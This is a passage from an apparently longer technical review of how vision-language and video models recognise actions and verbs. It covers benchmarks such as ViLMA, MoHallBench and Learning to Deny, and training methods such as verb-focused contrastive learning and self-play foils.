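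Lei and colleagues also found an error that a question about "someone" can't reveal. In 200 scenes where people near each other were doing different things, Qwen2.5-VL attributed a neighbour's action to the target person in 22% of cases. For instance, it reported that a defending player was throwing the ball when he was blocking it. In *Verb Mirage*, the correct answer to "Is someone throwing a ball?" would be "yes" for that image, so the model would get credit even if it had picked the wrong player.

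### A test where activities look easy

One set of results in *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the idea that models are poor at verbs. The study was mainly about cause and effect. It tested whether models prefer "The woman's holding an umbrella is caused by the rain" to the reverse, and most models scored close to chance. To check that the models could recognise what was in the pictures, the study also paired each of 1,947 images with two true captions and two false ones with an altered object or activity. A model passed an item if both true captions scored above both false ones, which would happen one time in six with random scores.

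The scores ranged from 71.9% for FLAVA to 95.5% for the larger BLIP model, and two versions of CLIP scored 76.5% and 85.3%. Weng and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are good at recognising objects and activities.

The false captions don't isolate the activity, though. GPT-4-turbo wrote them, and its instructions allowed it to introduce a new object as the subject and to change the verb, colour, weather and gender as well. It could also keep the activity and change only the object. A model being tested could therefore reject many captions by checking only the nouns, and the high scores don't rule out weak verb grounding.

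The control also included only models that produce match scores, not generative ones. For the questions about cause and effect, however, the researchers asked the generative models about each caption separately and compared the probabilities of "yes". This works like pairwise ranking, so a general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't affect the result. For the girl on the grass, a tester could likewise compare the probability of "yes" for "Is she lying?" and "Is she sitting?", ideally using a photograph of each posture.

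### When the unlikely sentence is true

In *Verb Mirage*, the true action is often also the likely one. *Seeing vs. Believing* uses 400 artificial images, created by Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in which the likely description is always wrong. For example, a rabbit chases a tiger, or a bear cub bottle-feeds a zookeeper. The model chooses between the ordinary sentence and the same sentence with the roles reversed. People checked that each image clearly showed the reversed version.

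The researchers also had each model describe the image. Three strong models then chose between the sentences using only the description. The last column gives their average accuracy.

| Model | Model's own choice | Choice based on its description |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.8 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 89.3 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | 83.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
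| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking, 8B | 64.0 | 69.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 47.5 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 42.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct, 8B | 38.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 36.0 | 59.6 |

Several of the open models that answer immediately score clearly below chance, although Ling and colleagues describe the whole group as performing at chance. Random guessing on 400 items would nearly always score between 45% and 55%. The models below chance tend to pick the ordinary sentence even though the picture contradicts it.

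Qwen3-VL-Instruct often seems to detect who is doing what to whom but choose the more likely sentence anyway. It chooses correctly for only 38% of the images, but other models choose the right sentence 76% of the time when given its descriptions. Its accuracy rose to 64% when the researchers let it reason in writing before answering, and to 75% with detailed instructions on how to reason. A model can therefore score low on a verb question because of how it answers, rather than because it failed to detect the action.

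Reasoning also produced some new mistakes. When shown a toy mouse swatting a cat, Gemma 3 rejected the correct sentence as "physically impossible".

In this test, the odd sentence is always the right one. A model that worked out that the pictures were strange could score 100% by always choosing the stranger sentence, without using the image. Adding an ordinary picture for each pair of sentences, as in Winoground, would prevent this. Both sentences also contain the same verb, so the test measures whether a model can tell who is acting on whom, not whether it can tell one action from another.

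Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did well on these images, but they are no longer the strongest models. No verb test seems to have been published for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable.

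## Video tests where the motion decides the verb

A photograph of a hand on a half-open door fits both "She opens the door" and "She closes the door". A model may pick the wrong caption because the photograph doesn't show which way the door is moving. The same problem arises with picking something up or putting it down, and with entering or leaving a room. A photograph can distinguish lying from sitting, because a posture is visible at a single moment.

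A still image can help to tell such opposites apart, although *STAIR Actions* (2018), a paper on a dataset of home videos, claims that it never does. Bagad and Zisserman (2025), in *Chirality in Action*, collected 110 groups of opposite actions from three video datasets and trained simple classifiers to separate them, using features that an image model had computed for each frame. On one of the datasets, a single frame from the start or end of a clip worked fairly well, because it sometimes showed the object already open or still closed. The whole sequence worked much better, and adding frames raised accuracy up to about 16 frames. Averaging the frames, which discards their order, lowered accuracy noticeably.

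Image benchmarks leave out many of the cases that a still image cannot decide. Hendricks and Nematzadeh took some of the verbs in SVO-Probes from imSitu, whose annotators had marked them as recognisable in pictures. The other verbs only had to be common in captions, so the set includes "arrive" and "reach". But workers then had to find the verb in each photograph and reject the caption for the foil photograph, and a half-open door should fail that check. The 2021 model also did worse on the imSitu verbs than on the rest, although it would be expected to do better on them if actions that photographs cannot show were causing its errors. The objection therefore probably explains little of the low verb scores on SVO-Probes, but it does mean that tests with photographs leave a whole class of verbs almost untested.

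### Folding or unfolding

*ViLMA* (Kesen, Pedrotti and colleagues, 2023) is a set of video tests that includes such verbs. One test pairs a video with the captions "Someone folds the paper" and "Someone unfolds the paper", and the model must score the correct caption higher. The wording alone helps very little. Without the video, GPT-2 scored 51.3% and OPT, a larger language model, scored 54.1%, where guessing would score 50%.

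Each video also has a prerequisite test about the object, such as choosing between "Someone folds the paper" and "Someone folds the laundry". A model that fails this test may get the verb wrong because it hasn't recognised the paper. If it passes and still picks "unfolds", the noun probably didn't cause the error. The next table gives results for 314 videos. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the share of videos with the correct verb among those where the model got the object right.

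| Model | Object right | Verb right | Both right | Verb right, given object right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.0 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 62 |
| BLIP-2 | 75.2 | 56.4 | 41.4 | 55 |
| VideoCLIP | 48.7 | 51.0 | 25.8 | 53 |
| CLIP4Clip | 94.3 | 56.7 | 55.1 | 58 |
| Merlot Reserve | 93.0 | 62.4 | 58.9 | 63 |
| VindLU | 85.7 | 63.1 | 54.1 | 63 |

CLIP got the verb wrong in 39.8% of the videos, and it had passed the object test in nine out of ten of those, so its errors are mostly about the verb. VideoCLIP is at chance on both tests, so its low verb score isn't evidence of a particular problem with verbs.

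CLIP and BLIP-2 are image models. Kesen and colleagues gave them eight frames and averaged the match scores, so the models had no information about the order of events. The best of the 12 video models beat CLIP by only three points, well within the margin of error. Anything the video models had learned about time gave them no detectable advantage on verbs that depend on it.

Some foils in the object test are easy to reject because they are abstract, as in "Someone spreads the word" for a video of someone spreading grapes, so a model can pass without recognising much. But the foils are often more common phrases than the true captions, so a preference for common phrases can't explain a score of 93%. GPT-2, a text-only model, passed only 18.5% of the time.

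Kesen and colleagues conclude from the drop between the "verb" and "both" columns that many correct answers were accidental or relied on spurious features. The drop alone doesn't show this, because requiring a second success lowers the score of any imperfect model and lowers chance accuracy from 50% to 25%. If CLIP's successes on the two tests were unrelated, it would pass both 56.0% of the time, close to the observed 57.3%. The human labels are also somewhat uncertain, since all three annotators chose the true caption for only 201 of the 466 videos that passed validation.

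A second test uses film clips and replaces the verb, as in "A shirtless man opens the window hurriedly" against "smashes the window". The wording helps a great deal here, since OPT, a text-only language model, scored 71.9% without the video, and no video model scored above 56.6%. BLIP-2 reached 78.1%, but the tested version contains the same OPT model, and most of its success probably came from the wording. It got the verb right 79% of the time when it had passed the object test and 75% when it had failed it, so its accuracy on verbs hardly depended on whether it had recognised the object.

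*InstrAct* has a similar test with 2,000 instructional videos, each with nine wrong captions that change the action but keep the objects. OPT's score on the film clips shows that a model can also choose the most ordinary sentence, so this design doesn't force models to rely purely on motion, although the paper says it does.

### When the expected action never happens

In *Learning to Deny*, Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026) tested whether models can tell that an action is missing. They started from UCF101, a standard set of clips showing 101 kinds of action, such as playing the piano or dunking a basketball. For each action, they searched YouTube for videos with the usual people, objects and surroundings, and extracted clips of about seven seconds in which the action never takes place. Annotators checked every clip and discarded about 20%. The test set has 3,549 clips without the action and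 675 with it. The two kinds of clip come from different videos, so they show the same type of scene but not the same people or room.

Some of the clips without the action show only the setting, such as a person near a piano. Others show people doing something else in the same setting, such as dribbling and passing on a basketball court without a dunk. A partial movement doesn't count as the action, so someone who only moves a golf club slightly isn't swinging it.

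The models chose among eleven descriptions, one of them "None of the choices". For clips without the action, the list included the action the scene suggests and nine unrelated actions. Abdullah and colleagues tested 20 models and found that most scored above 85% on ordinary UCF101 clips but below 50% on clips without the action. The table shows some of these models, with scores for clips that contain the action in the second column and scores for clips without it in the others.

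| Model | Action present | Absent | Absent, tempting option removed | Absent, yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3, 7B | 96.0 | 51.5 | 98.4 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 97.6 | 45.7 | 98.9 | 67.1 |
| Ovis2.5, 9B | 97.5 | 34.1 | 93.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 95.4 | 25.1 | 94.9 | 61.3 |
| Oryx, 7B | 85.6 | 22.1 | 83.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1 | 21.5 | 93.8 | 64.9 |

Without the tempting option, all but two of the models scored between 83% and 99%, so those models can evidently answer "None" when nothing on the list suits the scene. The tempting option, when present, is the only description that fits the setting, so a model that picks the closest match without checking whether it is true will fail. Scores also depend heavily on the question format. VideoLLaMA3 is the best model with eleven options and the worst with a yes-or-no question, while Oryx does far better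 on the yes-or-no question than on the list.

People scored 86.6%, but they only had to judge whether one named action was absent. The fairer comparison is with the yes-or-no scores in the last column, where the best model is about seven points behind. Even that isn't quite fair, because those scores cover only absent actions, so a model that often says "no" would score well.

Acceptance bias, which also affects answers to questions about photographs, explains only some of the errors. Bias alone would spread the errors evenly over the clips, but a clip that misled a model in one format tended to mislead it in the other (the average correlation was 0.39), so some scenes are more likely to mislead models than others.

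Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. Of the four reasoning models that had a standard counterpart, only Ovis2.5 improved, from 34.1% to 40.4%. The others' reasoning tended to lead to the most plausible action. A long prompt that told Ovis2.5 to check for contact and movement before naming an action raised its score more, from 16.0% to 37.4%, on questions made from another video dataset. But the right answer to those questions was always "None", so a greater tendency to answer "None" would also raise the score.

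Missing motion can explain few of these failures. A single frame often shows that a person near a piano isn't playing it, and most models did worse on clips with only the setting than on clips with another action.

### Three ways to tempt a model

*MoHallBench* has 11,306 clips and 40,493 questions, and sorts errors by possible cause. A model may report an action that isn't in the clip because it often occurs with something in the clip, is the expected next step in a sequence, or is close to the true action in meaning or appearance.

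Its yes-or-no questions come in opposite pairs, one asking whether the video shows the action and the other whether it shows no one doing it. A model that always answers "yes" gets one of the two right and scores 50%. A score far below 50% for absent actions means the model often answers both questions as if the action were present, which a habit of answering "yes" can't explain. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among ten open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

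| What suggests the absent action | Action present | Action absent |
|---|---|---|
| An object in the clip | 70–90 | 28–51 |
| The setting | 78–92 | 39–73 |
| A neighbouring action | 73–92 | 21–42 |
| The start of a sequence | 57–100 | 6–49 |
| An action with a similar meaning | 77–95 | 21–46 |
| A similar-looking clip | 87–96 | 22–43 |

The first row comes close to measuring the noun shortcut. Qwen3-VL correctly judged an action absent 57.3% of the time when the verb was uncommon for the object, but 22.9% of the time when it was very common. Among the common pairings, it was right 67.3% of the time for the verbs most specific to the object, 30.3% for verbs that go with almost anything, such as "pick up" and "put down", and 21.9% for those in between. Missing labels for everyday actions could explain part of this pattern, as with "hold" in HICO.

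Unfinished sequences caused the most errors. The researchers cut videos of dives before the diver reached the water, then asked Qwen3-VL about the entry into the water. The model was right 80.4% of the time when it saw the first 10% of the dive, 13.5% with the first 40%, and 0.5% with the first 70%, when the diver was still in the air. The question may suggest the ending, so the researchers also had ten models describe unfinished clips freely. Nine of them added the missing ending in 36% to 67% of their descriptions, and Tarsier2 did so in 5.7%.

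The test in the last row of the table is the closest to a verb foil. Its two clips come from the same video and show nearly the same people, objects and background, but only one contains the action. As the clips became more alike, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the clip without the action fell from 61.5% to 12.5%. A related Qwen model selected the similar clips, which may have made them especially hard for Qwen3-VL. Still, *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026) also reports difficulty with 100 pairs of clips that share a scene but differ in the action. Its model got 54 pairs right, and 71 after training that varied the footage around each action.

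### What changes and how it is done

A still picture can show some verbs better than others. Result verbs, such as "open", "fill" and "fold", describe what changes, while manner verbs, such as "stir", "sweep" and "walk", describe how someone acts. Ma and colleagues sorted the verbs in their study into 76 result verbs and 73 manner verbs, and set aside 23 ambiguous ones, including "catch" and "roll".

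Their model predicted a description of an action from one picture taken before it and one taken after. Some versions also learned to predict one of the pictures from the other picture and the description. If before-and-after pictures mainly reveal results, this extra training should help most with result verbs, and on real videos it did. The best version cut the average surprisal (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave the word) by 0.28 bits for result verbs and 0.15 bits for manner verbs. On a larger set with generated after-pictures, the final gains were almost the same, 0.63 and 0.58 bits, although the model learned the result verbs faster.

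Manner verbs were easier to predict from the real videos overall, even though neither picture shows any movement. This may be because the list includes verbs like "mop", "sew" and "shovel", whose tools are easy to see. A model can get such verbs right from the tool alone, so a manner verb doesn't necessarily test motion.

Whether the end state is enough to identify a result verb depends on the question. If a door has just been opened or closed, a picture of it open is enough to choose "opens" over "closes". The picture can't show that anyone opened the door, which may have been open all day. Ma and colleagues tested how much their model relied on the earlier and later pictures by replacing each with a random one. In a version that had learned to reconstruct the earlier picture, replacing the later picture raised the surprisal of familiar verbs by 5.04 bits, while replacing the earlier one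 raised it by only 0.16. In a version that had learned to predict the later picture, replacing either picture had about the same effect.

So a model can get nearly all the useful visual information from the end state, at least on these pictures. An image generator made the pictures to show a recognisable outcome, and every example contained an action, so the model never had to distinguish a door that someone had opened from one that had been open all along. The published results also combine both kinds of verb.

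Language also favours the end state. ViLMA tested whether models could identify the state of an object at the end of a video, such as whether paper was folded or unfolded. GPT-2 chose correctly 65.8% of the time without seeing the video, but only 40.2% of the time when the question was about the state at the beginning. CLIP showed the same pattern more weakly, with 57.1% and 46.9%.

### Back to the photograph

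"A girl sits on grass" remains a fair test. Ma and colleagues list "sit" as a result verb, presumably because it can mean sitting down, but the caption can also describe a posture, which one photograph is enough to check. Testing "open" or "fold" requires either a picture of the state before the action or a caption that describes only the state, such as "The door is open".

The near-chance scores on folding and unfolding therefore don't carry over to photographs of people sitting or lying. Those scores reflect how poorly the video models of 2023 used the order of frames, which photographs lack. The errors with the piano and the diver do carry over, because the models answered with what usually happens in such scenes even though the visible evidence was already sufficient. The exact percentages don't carry over, since the answer format alone changed some models' scores by tens of points.

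Researchers could compare people and models directly by showing both the same single frame from each clip, then the full clip. If people can name the action from the frame but a model can't, the model's failure isn't due to the missing motion. Items for which people also need the full clip belong in a video test.

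## Training models on altered verbs

Training experiments give better evidence about why a model fails on verbs than tests do, since tests rarely show the cause. If researchers change one part of a model's training and its verb scores rise, the original training probably lacked something that the change supplied. That may not have been evidence about actions, because the model may instead have become better at recognising objects, become less likely to answer "yes", or learned what artificial captions look like.

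### A surplus of nouns

In *Verb Mirage*, Wang and colleagues counted 4 to 10 nouns for every verb in datasets commonly used to train generative models. They attribute this to a lack of interest in action datasets and to English having more nouns than verbs.

Some surplus of nouns over verbs is normal, since even "A girl lies on grass" has two nouns and one verb. Large datasets still contain many verbs, and a model could learn from them if its training task required it to. The task may therefore matter more than the number of verbs.

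### How nouns can satisfy the training objective

CLIP and similar models learn from a contrastive loss. The model receives a batch of $B$ images with their captions and has to pick out the right caption for each image. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\sigma}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s_{ij}/\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The loss approaches zero when the true caption scores far above the others. A second loss does the same for captions choosing among images.

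Suppose the batch contains "A girl lies on grass" and three captions about other things, such as "A man cuts an apple". A model that ignores verbs gives the photograph of the girl a similarity of 0.3 with the caption whose nouns match and 0.1 with the others. With $\sigma=0.05$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1+3e^{-(0.3-0.1)/0.05}\right)\approx 0.05$$

The model can bring this loss arbitrarily close to zero by separating the nouns further. Adding the false caption "A girl sits on grass" to the batch, which the model also scores 0.3, raises the loss to 0.72. Better noun matching can't bring it below $\log 2\approx 0.69$, because the true and false captions remain tied. If the model used the girl's posture to lower the false caption's score to 0.2, the loss would drop to 0.17.

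*Verbs in Action* (Momeni, Caron and colleagues, 2023) argues that ordinary batches rarely contain two captions that share a context but differ in the verb, because existing datasets have few such captions. If this is right, adding more of them should improve verb scores.

### Adding captions with the wrong verb

Momeni and colleagues tested this by training a video version of CLIP on 481,000 three-second clips that people had described. Their method, Verb-Focused Contrastive learning, adds two things to the ordinary loss.

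The first is a set of verb foils. The language model PaLM rewrote each caption ten times, with instructions to change only the action verbs. "Two brown horses eating grass", for example, became "two brown horses running on the grass". The second is a verb-phrase loss, for which PaLM extracted a phrase such as "eating grass" from each caption. The model being trained then had to match each clip to its own phrase rather than to those from other clips. Nouns can help with this task too, since "grass" alone may identify the right phrase.

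The foils created a new problem. In ordinary contrastive training, every verb phrase serves as a wrong answer $B-1$ times for each time it serves as a right one. But if a phrase occurs $S$ times in the original captions and $G$ times in the generated ones, and every clip in the batch is compared with every generated caption, the ratio becomes

$$R=(B-1)+B\,\frac{G}{S}$$

A phrase that PaLM uses often is then mostly a wrong answer, and the model can learn to avoid it whatever the video shows. The researchers measured this imbalance as a ratio, which was about six times higher for "curling hair" than for "brushing hair". The model labelled 33 clips of curling as brushing and 31 as curling.

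To correct this, Momeni and colleagues compared each generated caption only with its own clip. They also discarded generated captions until each verb phrase occurred about as often in them as in the original captions. This left 0.9 million of the 8.7 million generated captions. The model then labelled 55 clips of curling correctly and 7 as brushing.

The next table shows the effect of each change on two tests. In the first, the model chooses from five captions for a video, one of which is correct and one of which is a verb foil. A model that matched only nouns would score about 50%, since it could usually reject the three unrelated captions. In the second, Kinetics-400, the model chooses the right label for a video from 400 human actions.

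| Training | Caption test with a verb foil | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive loss | 69.9 | 55.6 |
| Plus foils with random verbs | 73.6 | 55.0 |
| Plus foils with antonyms | 72.4 | 55.4 |
| Plus foils from T5, another language model | 75.1 | 55.8 |
| Plus foils from PaLM | 78.0 | 55.8 |
| Plus foils from PaLM, without balancing | 80.5 | 54.5 |
| Plus true captions with synonyms | 69.3 | 55.4 |
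| Plus verb-phrase loss only | 70.3 | 57.6 |
| Plus PaLM foils and verb-phrase loss | 76.3 | 58.5 |

The gain on the caption test seems to have depended on wrong verbs in familiar contexts. Extra text alone doesn't explain it, because true captions with synonyms lowered the score slightly. But the PaLM foils raised the Kinetics score by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.0 for the verb-phrase loss. Learning to reject a wrong verb in a sentence apparently did little to help the model name an action.

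Some foils were also poor. One of PaLM's rewrites of "a person draws a dragon" was "a person doodles a dragon", which is probably true of the same video. The filter removed only rewrites that kept the original verb, so training sometimes penalized the model for accepting a true caption.

### The result on SVO-Probes

Momeni and colleagues also tested the model on SVO-Probes, repeating each photograph to make a motionless video. They report average precision, the same kind of ranking measure that Wang and colleagues used for LLaVA-1.5. The model in the last row was also trained with a version of the loss that gives more weight to the most similar wrong answers.

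| Model | All pairs | Verb foils |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.3 | 52.3 |
| Ordinary training on the video captions | 60.2 | 61.9 |
| Verb-focused training | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Verb-focused training, weighted loss | 61.8 | 64.6 |

Most of the improvement over CLIP came from ordinary training on the captioned clips. This training improved results on the whole dataset more than on verb foils, so the gain isn't evidence that CLIP particularly lacked verb training. The verb-focused additions helped more with verbs, but they added only 2.0 points when the loss was kept the same.

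The scores look low next to CLIP's pairwise ranking accuracy of about 80%, partly because average precision also compares scores across different captions. Verbs are not easier than the other roles here, even though the numbers in the last column are higher. Average precision rises with the share of true pairs, which is probably larger when the subject and object foils are left out.

### Does learning about objects help with verbs?

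X-VLM was one of the best models on SVO-Probes in 2023, though it had no special training on verbs. It learned from ordinary captions and from phrases such as "a cute brown dog" attached to boxes in the image. To find out why it did well, Bugliarello and colleagues rebuilt X-VLM and its predecessor ALBEF and trained both on the same 4 million images.

| Training | SVO-Probes, pairwise ranking |
|---|---|
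| ALBEF, captions only | 85.9 |
| Plus labels and phrases for objects, boxes ignored | 85.9 |
| Plus predicting where the box is | 86.0 |
| Plus matching each phrase to the inside of its box | 86.5 |
| Both box tasks (X-VLM) | 86.9 |

The extra data didn't improve the score until the model had to connect each phrase with a place in the image. Matching a phrase to its region helped more than predicting the region's box. The matching task hides everything outside the box, so the model can't use the surroundings. When the model trained on both tasks, short descriptions of regions brought the score to 86.6%, whereas simple object labels left it at 85.9% or 86.0%. Differences of a few tenths could be due to chance variation between training runs.

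PEVL, another model that builds on ALBEF, receives each object's position as numbers in the caption. It scored 86.2%, below the 88.6% of the ALBEF version it started from, so information about location doesn't help in every form.

These are averages over subject, verb and object foils, so they don't show whether the gain is mostly in the nouns. The original models' scores by role suggest that it isn't. With 4 million images, X-VLM beats ALBEF by 1.7 points on verb foils and by 0.8 on both subject and object foils. However, the two photographs in a verb item often differ in their objects too, as in the kayak example, so better object detection alone could produce the gain on verb foils.

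VALSE's action replacement test avoids this problem because the photograph stays the same. On this test, the largest X-VLM beats the largest ALBEF by 1.6 points, or about ten of the 648 items, which could easily be luck. Bugliarello and colleagues also found that scores on this test and on SVO-Probes' verb foils tended to rise and fall together during training, with a correlation of 0.55. The two tests may therefore measure something in common, though general progress during training would also produce a correlation. X-VLM's results show at most that training on objects can raise a verb score, not that the model uses more evidence of the action.

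Behjati and Henderson (2025) found a trade-off in *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions*. They trained a text encoder to sort the words of a caption into four groups, which turned out to resemble phrases such as "a brown dog". They paired it with GroupViT's image encoder, which sorts parts of the image into objects. The model had to be able to reconstruct the caption from the word groups.

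| Model | Subjects | Verbs | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text encoder | 80.5 | 69.5 | 89.0 |
| Grouped words | 80.3 | 70.1 | 90.4 |
| Same design without reconstruction | 78.2 | 72.6 | 89.1 |
| GroupViT | 81.6 | 77.3 | 91.7 |

Without the reconstruction task, the groups no longer formed phrases, and the model got better at verbs but worse at nouns. Behjati and Henderson suggest that understanding a verb means combining information about several objects, which is harder when the representation is divided by object. Their explanation is plausible, but the model improved on verbs by only 2.5 points.

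GroupViT's own text encoder is larger than the ordinary encoder and was trained on about ten times as many captions. It scores 7.8 points higher on verbs and 2.7 points higher on objects, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that verbs take more examples to learn. Relative to the ordinary encoder's errors, however, the gains are about equal, since errors fall by roughly a quarter on both verbs and objects.

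Objects also matter in SANTA, a method designed for actions in video (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment*). SANTA follows each object through a video and matches it to the phrase that names it. Another component combines the objects involved in an action and matches the result to the verb.

The researchers scored the model's descriptions by how well their actions agreed with those in a reference caption. Training the model to match objects raised this score from 25.5 to 28.9, and also training it to match actions raised it further, to 29.9. Object training thus helped more than action training, at least when it came first. The reason may be the noun shortcut again, since a model that identifies the tool can often guess the verb. In one example, SANTA correctly described someone "mopping"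 with a "mop", where another method reported "sweep" and "broom".

### A better score from saying "no" more often

Methods for reducing object errors did not work for verbs in Wang and colleagues' tests. They tried REVERIE, HaloQuest and Octopus, which train a model further to reduce false reports of objects, as well as the methods that need no retraining. They then trained LLaVA-1.5 on 60,000 examples from Pangea, which combines existing action datasets. The examples covered 280 of Pangea's 290 verb categories.

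The table shows results for questions that name the object. The two acceptance rates and $d'$, the measure of separation used above, are calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Yes-or-no accuracy | True actions accepted | False actions accepted | $d'$ | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.2 | 97% | 71% | 1.4 | 57.4 |
| HaloQuest | 70.6 | 81% | 35% | 1.3 | 55.2 |
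| Trained on actions | 78.5 | 69% | 17% | 1.5 | 61.7 |

Training on actions raised yes-or-no accuracy by 26 points, but $d'$ hardly changed. The model mostly became stricter, rejecting nearly a third of the true actions. Training on HaloQuest, which doesn't emphasize verbs, had a similar effect. When the question didn't name the object, the model trained on actions was even stricter. It accepted only 54% of the true actions, down from 98% before training, and its F1 stayed at about 62%.

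Multiple choice is better evidence here, because a habit of answering "yes" can't affect it. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points with the object named and by 9.8 points without it. Some of this gain may come from recognising actions better, and some could come from choosing more consistently when the options changed places. REVERIE and Octopus lowered both multiple-choice scores.

It is less clear why the object remedies failed. Some of them try to make a model rely more on the image, but more attention to the image doesn't guarantee a better judgement about the verb. When the right answer was "no", LLaVA-1.5 tended to give the image more attention in its wrong answers than in its right ones. VCD, which compares a model's responses to the original image and a distorted one, left Qwen-VL's answer probabilities unchanged for 18,600 of 20,000 samples.

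### Did the model learn verbs or the generator?

A model trained on generated foils may learn to recognise the generator's style. In Verb-Focused Contrastive learning, PaLM's captions appear only as wrong answers, so the text encoder could lower the score of any sentence that sounds like PaLM, regardless of the video. Balancing prevents this for individual verb phrases, but not for wording in general or sentence length. Madhyastha and colleagues showed with FOIL how much such clues can reveal. Training a text-only classifier like theirs on the PaLM captions would test for the problem directly.

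The existing ablations indirectly test whether the model mainly learned patterns specific to one generator's text. If it had, training on T5's foils should have helped more than training on PaLM's, because T5 produced the verb foils in the five-caption test. Instead, PaLM's foils helped more. The two language models may still share habits, such as choosing common verbs. The unbalanced foils are also a reason for caution, because training on them gave a higher score on this test but a lower one on Kinetics. Momeni and colleagues attribute the higher score to the larger number of foils, but the model may also have learned which verbs tend to appear in them.

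SVO-Probes is a cleaner test of transfer, because a model can't use the caption's wording alone to tell the right photograph from the wrong one. The 2.0-point gain there can't come from recognising PaLM's style, although it may come partly from the verb-phrase loss. The full method also raised accuracy from 52.1% to 57.1% on 97 Kinetics actions that share a noun with another action, such as braiding hair and brushing hair. The Kinetics labels don't come from PaLM either.

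SANTA generates its foils with the model being trained. The model describes a video while the words for the correct objects and actions are blocked, which exposes the mistakes it is most likely to make. These foils worked better than ones written by GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on VidHal, a separate set of multiple-choice questions, where accuracy on actions rose from 83.1% to 85.8%.

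Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, go further and let the foils change as the model learns. Their method, PROVE, uses one model in three roles:

1. As an editor, it changes one detail of a true caption. It earns a reward if the error goes unnoticed or survives the repair.
2. As a judge, it decides whether the edited caption fits the image and explains why.
3. As a repairer, it uses the explanation to correct the caption, and the judge checks the result.

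The edits change objects, attributes, counts and relations. Verbs have no separate category, and the published example of a relation edit replaces "standing indoors" with "standing outside", which leaves the verb the same. Improvements on relations therefore can't be read as improvements on verbs.

Training with self-play raised Qwen3.5-2B's average over four benchmarks from 83.2% to 86.9%. Training on a fixed set of foils of the same four types raised it to 85.0%, so about half of the gain didn't require self-play. When Huang and colleagues left relation edits out of training, the model kept 48% of its gain on relations, so part of what it learned evidently carried over to a kind of edit it hadn't trained on.

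The gain was much smaller on foils without easy language clues. On ARO, a test of attributes and relations, the score rose by 7 points. On SugarCrepe, whose foils are filtered to remove such clues, it rose only from 93.8% to 94.2%. SugarCrepe left less room for improvement, but the error rate also fell by a smaller proportion.

In self-play, a model that judges its own edits can reward itself for a mistake. Measured against labels from outside the training loop, the model's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.8% to 83.6%. Even after training, only 64.2% of its attempts had a valid edit, a correct diagnosis, a faithful repair and a correct final judgement.

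The most useful training material for verbs would pair each altered caption with an image or video that it fits. Every caption would then be right for one image or video and wrong for another, so a model could not judge it by its style alone. Momeni and colleagues searched a large collection for such videos, but long, detailed captions often had no exact match.
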